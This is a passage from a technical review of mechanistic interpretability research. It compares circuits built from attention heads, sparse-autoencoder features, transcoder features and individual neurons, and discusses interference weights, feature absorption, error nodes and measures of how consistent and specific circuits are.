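We also need to know which attention heads each edge depends on. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so for this purpose Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. They drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in sequence and each head's contribution is easy to compute. However, they lost the linearity that transcoders provide across MLP blocks, and they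 acknowledge that the resulting edges may be hard to interpret or depend heavily on the prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads passes information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. Other heads later attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features in these later heads' attention scores, the model began to predict generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when some stop attending, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 Small.

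A different prompt shows why the identity of the heads can matter. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, important edges start from features on "banana", but the heads explain the different answers, not the differences between those features. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the scores of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check statements such as "18+5=23". A list of features alone would not have shown this mechanism, even though each feature had a meaningful label.

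The extension still explains a head's attention scores more fully than its attention pattern. Tokens compete for attention, so a head may attend to one token partly because the others have low scores. Finding the features responsible for those low scores takes manual inspection.

An edge can also depend on many attention heads and key–query pairs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse reduced both numbers. Across ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution on an edge. However, this simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

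### What happens on other prompts

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on its prompt, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons work when someone already suspects what to vary, but a dictionary has millions of inactive features to choose from.

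Individual features also make it hard to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt recurs on another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features promote "during" in some contexts. They also found that features tend to become less general as the dictionary grows, a problem known as feature splitting. Grouping features into supernodes makes a single graph easier to read, but another prompt may activate different members of the same group.

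One possible solution is to describe connections that don't depend on the prompt. If $D_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ and $E_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, the global or "virtual" weight between them is

$$V_{st} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} D_{s,\ell},\; E_t \Bigr\rangle$$

This is the part of $w_{s \to t}$ that travels directly through the residual stream. It is the same on every prompt, but it omits everything that attention heads carry.

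Many of these weights are also misleading. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the dictionary has features, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Two unrelated features can therefore have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. Researchers call this interference. It doesn't harm the model if the two features are never active together, but a reader can't tell from the weights alone that the connection is unused. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest weights led to features with no clear relation to games. In a wider sample, a significant proportion of even the extremely large positive weights linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

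Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their team's main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for one prompt automatically excludes connections from features that are inactive on that prompt, so its edges are cleaner, but it covers only that prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues tried to recover the useful weights by taking account of how often features are active together. They multiplied each weight by the average activation of the source, giving more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active:

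$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

With target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But the adjustment can also make a tiny weight look important if the two features often occur together. It also handles inhibition badly. If $s$ always prevents $t$ from becoming active, the product $a_s a_t$ is always zero, so a very important connection disappears.

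The clearest success came from restricting the domain. On "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's attribution graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5, and the other pathways narrow the answer to 95. When the features for the final 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

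To see whether this pattern was general, Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the global weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features and "7 + 8" features. The graph for 36+59 leaves out the "7 + 8" features because they aren't relevant to that sum. Addition suits this method unusually well, because the researchers can plot exactly when each feature is active across the whole task. Even here, they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples from ordinary text.

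Removing interference is harder without such a restriction. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. They estimated how much each weight affects the model's predictions and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the model's training loss was about 3.3), and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07.

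This shows that most of the weights have little effect, but the remaining 15 per cent still number about 50 million, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits. They suspect that researchers also need better units than the current features.

### Combining features across a dataset

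A circuit can also cover many prompts without relying on global weights. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They treated each feature and each autoencoder error as a node and estimated its effect with averaged gradients, much as EAP-IG does. They averaged the effects over a dataset and kept the nodes and edges whose effects were above a threshold. They kept token positions separate for prompts that followed a template, but for other text they summed each node's effects over all positions before averaging.

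On subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars", a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. These counts make feature circuits look simpler than they are, because a single error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activity. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of removing error nodes. Removing those for the residual stream severely reduced performance, while removing only those for attention and MLP outputs reduced it less.

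The circuits are also less general than the averages suggest. Features in the early layers tend to respond to specific words, so Marks and colleagues didn't expect them to carry over to new sentences and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), they chose an 86-node circuit small enough to label by hand. One pathway in it detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another carries this information past the end of the clause. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance depended on nodes outside it.

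The labels are useful even when a circuit is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and removed them. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. They had to abandon the same experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

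Averaging can also combine different mechanisms into one circuit. For a group of texts where the model predicts the next item in a sequence, Marks and colleagues found a circuit containing both general features for counting upwards and features that copy from a specific earlier pattern, such as an "A3" that came before a second "A". A reader would have to return to individual prompts to find out when the model uses each.

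### What the error terms and pruning hide

Error nodes are gaps in the explanation. They affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure these gaps with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

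On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement. Small gaps accumulate along a path, so if features account for 80 per cent of the input at every step, they account for 64 per cent after two steps and 41 per cent after four. Separate transcoders for each layer tend to produce longer paths, which helps to explain why they scored almost as well on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement.

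The gaps can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software written with erratic capitals and scrambled words. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Error nodes also limited Kamath and colleagues' work on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. They found that heads attend to the right option because "correct answer" features are active there, but these nodes obscured how the model had recognised that answer.

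Better dictionaries gradually reduce the problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes transcoders whose layers share one limit on the number of active features, so some layers can use more than others. With 360 active features per token, sharing the limit raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed limit for each layer, averaged over 100 prompts.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features preserve the model's predictions, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse replacements made from the model's own neurons. The transcoders' reconstruction error lay between those of two neuron-based versions, but replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of the neuron-based versions did. The paper classes the replacement score as a measure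 of reconstruction, despite its name. A graph can therefore score well even if its features would produce the wrong predictions without the error terms.

Pruning leaves out even more. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87 under light pruning, 55 nodes and 0.70 under their default setting, and 27 nodes and 0.58 under a stricter one. The published diagrams are smaller still because they omit features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as "this is a math problem". The researchers deliberately didn't measure how much behaviour these final diagrams explain.

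Even a graph without errors could describe the wrong mechanism, since a transcoder might produce the right MLP outputs in a different way from the original model. The short paths that make cross-layer graphs readable increase this risk. In the Copenhagen example, the layer-by-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this reinforcement, which may also occur in the original model.

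Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models by perturbing features in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Tests of individual graphs were more encouraging, though they covered only a short range of layers. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. In the case studies, the researchers usually perturbed whole supernodes, chose the range of layers with the largest effect and checked whether other supernodes rose or fell as expected. They therefore tested most of their explanations at a coarser scale than individual features.

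## Do features and neurons have a natural size?

Before researchers can draw a circuit of features, they have to train a dictionary and choose how many features it contains and how many can be active at once. The architecture, by contrast, fixes the number of neurons. A circuit of features is therefore less direct evidence than it looks, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a feature graph as a hypothesis about the computation.

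The features keep changing as the dictionary grows. If networks had a definite set of features, a large enough dictionary would contain them all and enlarging it further would change little, so the choice of dictionary would matter less.

### From "starts with S" to "short"

In feature splitting, the best-known change, a feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate features for algebra and geometry in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is easy to check. Gemma 2 2B can complete "dog has the first letter:" with "D". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with that letter from other words. They then looked for matching features in public dictionaries.

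One dictionary had two features for the letter L, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens that begin with a capital "L". This ordinary splitting does little harm because both features are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

The letter S was harder. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", but it is inactive on the token "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe as feature 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 does when active.

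To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated the features active on "short" one at a time. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating what was left no longer had a significant effect. They use the term feature absorption for cases where a specific feature takes over part of a general one, and the general feature then stops being active where it should be.

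Absorption follows from the way researchers train dictionaries. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, $v_S$ for the initial and $v_{\text{short}}$ for the word, each of length 1. A dictionary can represent it with two features or with a merged one:

$$1 \cdot v_S + 1 \cdot v_{\text{short}} \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{v_S + v_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both sides reproduce the activation perfectly, but the left side uses two active features with a total activation of 2, while the right side uses one with an activation of about 1.41. Any penalty on activity therefore favours the merged feature, provided that the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

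Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the dictionary merged the two in this way.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Letting more features be active at once doesn't solve the problem, because the letter features then miss fewer words but respond to more wrong ones. The measured rates are probably too low, since the test counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates.

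A dictionary can also make the opposite error and keep a shared direction for fruit while losing the separate features for apples, bananas and pears. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this "absorption". It predicts the outcome by comparing the penalties for the two representations, and reports that these predictions correctly ordered families of concepts in dictionaries for Pythia-160M, including families held back for testing.

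### What happens to nodes and edges

In a hypothetical spelling circuit, a "starts with L" feature has an edge to a "say L" feature. If the first feature splits by case, the graph for "lion" contains the lowercase version and the graph for "London" contains the uppercase one. The two graphs no longer share a "starts with L" node, even if the model does the same thing for both words. Every edge into or out of the original node also has two versions.

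Splitting also affects circuits that are built from effects averaged over a dataset. Suppose a feature has an effect of 1 on every prompt. If it splits into two features that are each active on half of the prompts, each has an average effect of 0.5. If it splits into ten equal parts, the average is 0.1, which may be too low for any of them to enter the circuit.

Absorption is harder to notice. For most words that start with S, the path to "say S" runs through the "starts with S" node. For "short", it runs directly from the "short" node. The same letter direction is present in the model's activations in every case, but a reader could conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of "short" and uses a general rule for the other words. Ablating the "starts with S" feature would seem to support this conclusion, because the model would still spell "short" correctly. Chanin and colleagues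 warn that, for this reason, a sparse circuit may need many more features than expected to cover a behaviour.

### Larger dictionaries find different features

Splitting and absorption would be easier to accept if they stopped at some dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

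To test whether a dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues "stitched" dictionaries together by adding a feature from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the new feature should replace the similar ones already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their similarity to those in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every existing feature was below 0.7.

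By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest dictionary has no similar feature, and its average reconstruction error is 3.29 on inputs where that feature is active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. A small dictionary can therefore miss some concepts altogether, as well as describe others too broadly.

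Features in large dictionaries have the opposite problem, as many of them seem to be combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer has a feature for "blue".

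To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, or "meta-SAE", on the directions of the features in a 49,152-feature dictionary. It reconstructed each direction from a set of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four on average. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The basic directions resembled the features of ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

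The parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the feature directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that the list leaves out. The decomposition is good evidence that many features can be divided further, but it doesn't show that the smaller dictionary has the right pieces. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for their task.

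Even dictionaries of the same size can learn different features in different training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets a dictionary's initial weights. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

That figure may exaggerate the problem for circuits, which are built from features with large effects. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. They also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run, so the regions are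 properties of the network, but the directions chosen within them depend on the run.

### Keeping several sizes in one dictionary

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep broad and specific features in the same dictionary. Their method, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. The first few thousand must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction and $b$ a constant vector, the loss is

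$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \Bigl(b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Bigr) \right\|^2$$

plus a small auxiliary term. For Gemma 2 2B, the set of sizes $\mathcal{M}$ was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. In an ordinary dictionary, the general feature can switch off on "short" without making the reconstruction worse, because the specific feature can also supply the initial letter. Here, the first reconstruction can't use the later feature, so if the general feature switched off, that reconstruction would lose the initial letter and the loss would rise. Early features therefore have to stay active on all their cases, while later ones can add detail. A general feature can still switch off when the specific one is in the same group, however, since the two are always available together.

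Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter test to compare the Matryoshka dictionary with a standard one. With an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for the standard one. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one feature per letter on average, while the standard one split each letter across three.

However, the share of variance explained fell from 72 to 70 per cent, and training took about 50 per cent longer. Some loss of reconstruction accuracy was to be expected, because absorption reduces the number of active features needed. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with the standard dictionary, at least when more features were active.

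This is strong evidence that absorption comes largely from the training objective. But the researchers still choose the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$, and choosing different sizes would move the line between broad and specific features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

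### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries partly because neuron circuits seemed far too large, as in Marks and colleagues' comparison on subject–verb agreement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong neurons and a weak scoring method.

Earlier comparisons took the entries of an MLP block's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations inside the block instead. The block applies its nonlinear function to each hidden activation separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with individual units. The output vector has no such preferred axes. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than feature circuits.

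Their second change was to replace integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG, with a method called RelP. To make the nonlinear steps linear for a given prompt, RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation, as attribution graphs do. It also holds constant the factor $\sigma(x)$ by which the activation function in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies its input $x$. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, so that the total score stays the same from layer to layer. The score of a neuron $v$ is

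$$\left(v(x) - v(x')\right) \cdot \frac{\partial\, m_{\text{linear}}(x)}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are prompts with a singular and a plural subject, or the reverse, and $m$ is the gap between the logits of the two verb forms. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments.

Working in the original model, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts for each of four tasks to select neurons, and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. These circuits were as sparse as feature circuits, even though the feature circuits could include error nodes, so the comparison somewhat favours dictionaries. However, it covers only a simple grammatical skill, and the apparent size of a circuit depends on the scoring method as well as on the units.

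Edges were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

A small set of neurons can also be hard to interpret. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for this prompt and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups in an earlier attribution graph of a different model. But the groups seem more meaningful than some of their members. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

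Tests on the model supported most of the groups. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

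### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model whose neurons are easier to use as units, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections through which it could mix unrelated concepts.

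They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with all nodes outside the circuit fixed at their mean activations. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream, and the edges are single nonzero weights. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

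The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are hopeful that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

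A circuit for closing nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This led to the less obvious prediction that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Longer lists did make the complete model close nested lists wrongly, and they had the same effect on ordinary models of similar ability.

Setting more weights to zero while holding the total number of parameters constant made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both circuit size and prediction. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In harder tasks, some concepts are still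 spread over several nodes that also do other things.

The units can be even smaller, down to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one, which is not true of ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can have different roles in many circuits.

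To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model, the existing model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so this approach again relies on a learned dictionary.

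### What a micro-circuit is a claim about

A statement such as "these 100 features produce the answer" is therefore about both a model and a dictionary. Li and Subramani used dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features per layer. If they had used the 65,000-feature versions that Chanin and colleagues also tested, there would have been four times as many candidate units, and absorption would probably have been more common at the same sparsity. The circuits for two prompts might then have shared fewer features, even though the model was the same.

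Repeating an analysis with another dictionary size or seed can show which findings depend on these choices. The six groups in the Dallas example are encouraging because similar roles appeared in neurons and in transcoder features. However, the researchers knew the earlier groups when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be. Using neurons avoids having to choose a dictionary, but researchers still have to decide which neurons to count. In Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between hidden activations and block outputs changed the size of the circuit by a factor of 100.

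## How large is the trade-off when both scales are measured on the same models?

Li and Subramani identified circuits of components and circuits of neurons in the same models, using the same prompts and scoring methods, and measured how consistent and specific each kind was. Their five main models, which have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, are Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. Each contains 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

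The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, and answering three sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions in CopyColors are about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and those in ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are about school science. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to find circuits and another 200 to test them. They scored units with both EAP-IG and RelP.

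### The measures

Let $C_i$ be the highest-scoring $K$ per cent of units for prompt $i$, and let the task circuit $S_P$ be the units that appear in at least $P$ per cent of these circuits. Li and Subramani measure consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them are in the task circuit, that prompt contributes 0.875.

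A task circuit could be consistent and still be irrelevant to the answer, so they also measure necessity. They set the circuit's activations to zero and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after the same treatment of a random control set $R$. The control comes from outside the circuit and should contain the same number of units of each type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S_P \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

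For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is removed. The specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 20 when each of the other circuits is removed in turn, its gap is 40 points. The last measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

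The main results use $K = 10$ and $P = 50$. The reuse figure is the median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse@50 (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

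Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but removing one harms its own task hardly more than removing another task's circuit does. Neuron circuits recur less, but removing one harms its own task much more than removing another task's circuit does. The invented network of twelve neurons showed a similar trade-off. Component circuits also overlap more between tasks. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For neuron circuits, the index never exceeds 0.19 in any model, except between the two ARC tasks, which are nearly the same task and reach 0.35 to 0.56.

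Some neurons do recur across prompts, even though reuse is low overall. In Gemma 2 2B, about 170 neurons appear in at least half of the ARC Challenge circuits. Removing them lowers accuracy more than the control does, and the difference is at least 61 per cent of the model's baseline accuracy. These neurons make up only a few per cent of each prompt's list.

The length of those lists, about 24,000 neurons each in Gemma, may exaggerate the inconsistency. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. Many of the 24,000 may have almost no effect, so small fluctuations could decide which of them are included, and Reuse@$P$ counts them all equally. Reuse remained much lower for neurons at every circuit size, but even the smallest lists, at 1 per cent, had about 2,400 neurons.

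### Features behave like neurons

Li and Subramani tested whether sparse features might combine the strengths of both scales, since each feature can stand for something that recurs across prompts. They used sparse autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Mean reuse under EAP-IG was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, while component reuse was 91 to 100 per cent on every task. The specificity gaps for features and neurons were nearly equal, at 28.3 and 29.7 per cent of baseline accuracy.

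Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 4 per cent for neurons and 41 per cent for features. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller, averaging 226 members against 2,242 for neuron circuits. Feature splitting should reduce reuse in larger dictionaries, so the researchers repeated the test on three tasks with dictionaries four times as large. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition, which suggests that dictionary size isn't the main reason for the inconsistency.

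### Does merging neurons create the consistency?

Chance overlap can't explain the reuse figures, even though a model has far fewer components than neurons. If each circuit were a random 10 per cent of the units, a given unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A unit has to appear in 500 to enter the task circuit, so the task circuit would be empty at either scale and reuse would be zero.

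Merging neurons into blocks can still increase consistency without any change in the model. In a standard MLP block, the output is a linear function of the neurons' activations. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between those activations on the two prompts, $W$ the matrix that projects them back into the residual stream and $g$ the averaged gradient at the block's output, then EAP-IG gives the block the score

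$$(W\,\Delta h)^\top g = \sum_j \Delta h_j\,(W^\top g)_j$$

which is the sum of its neurons' scores. A block can have the same high total on every prompt while different neurons contribute to it each time. Suppose the scores of the 8,192 neurons in a Llama-3.2-3B block varied independently around the same positive average. Relative to its average, the block's total would vary about 90 times less than a single neuron's score ($\sqrt{8192} \approx 90$). Real neurons aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but some of the reuse at the component scale must come from this addition.

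High reuse also doesn't require the model to be good at the task. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through pretraining. When they counted only components that appeared in at least 95 per cent of the circuits, reuse was highest, at 44 to 67 per cent, during the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. During most of this training, the model was close to chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks. A consistent set of components can therefore reflect how the model processes any prompt of a certain form, even before it can solve the task.

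### How fair is the test of specificity?

The component circuits consist largely of MLP blocks, particularly under EAP-IG. In Gemma 2 2B, the component circuit for addition contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Removing it disables about 221,000 neurons, compared with about 850 for the neuron circuit. Removing the component circuit also damages other tasks, as expected when so many neurons are disabled.

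This difference in severity probably explains part of the gap in specificity. When Li and Subramani increased $K$ from 10 to 30 per cent, the specificity gap for neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. With $K$ at 1 per cent, by contrast, the component circuit for addition was specific in most models. A fairer comparison would choose circuits at each scale whose ablation does equal damage to their own task, then compare the damage to other tasks.

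A related problem is that the random control should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but some circuits leave too few to choose from. Only two lie outside Gemma's addition circuit, and none lie outside Llama-3.2-3B's, which contains all 28. Removing the control for these circuits can't take out a comparable part of the model, so the necessity of 0.56 for EAP-IG components is probably too high. RelP circuits in Gemma 2 2B contain at most 11 MLP blocks for any task, which leaves enough for a matching control. Average necessity in that model is 0.11 under RelP and 0.47 under EAP-IG, but the control may not account for the whole difference because the two methods also select different units.

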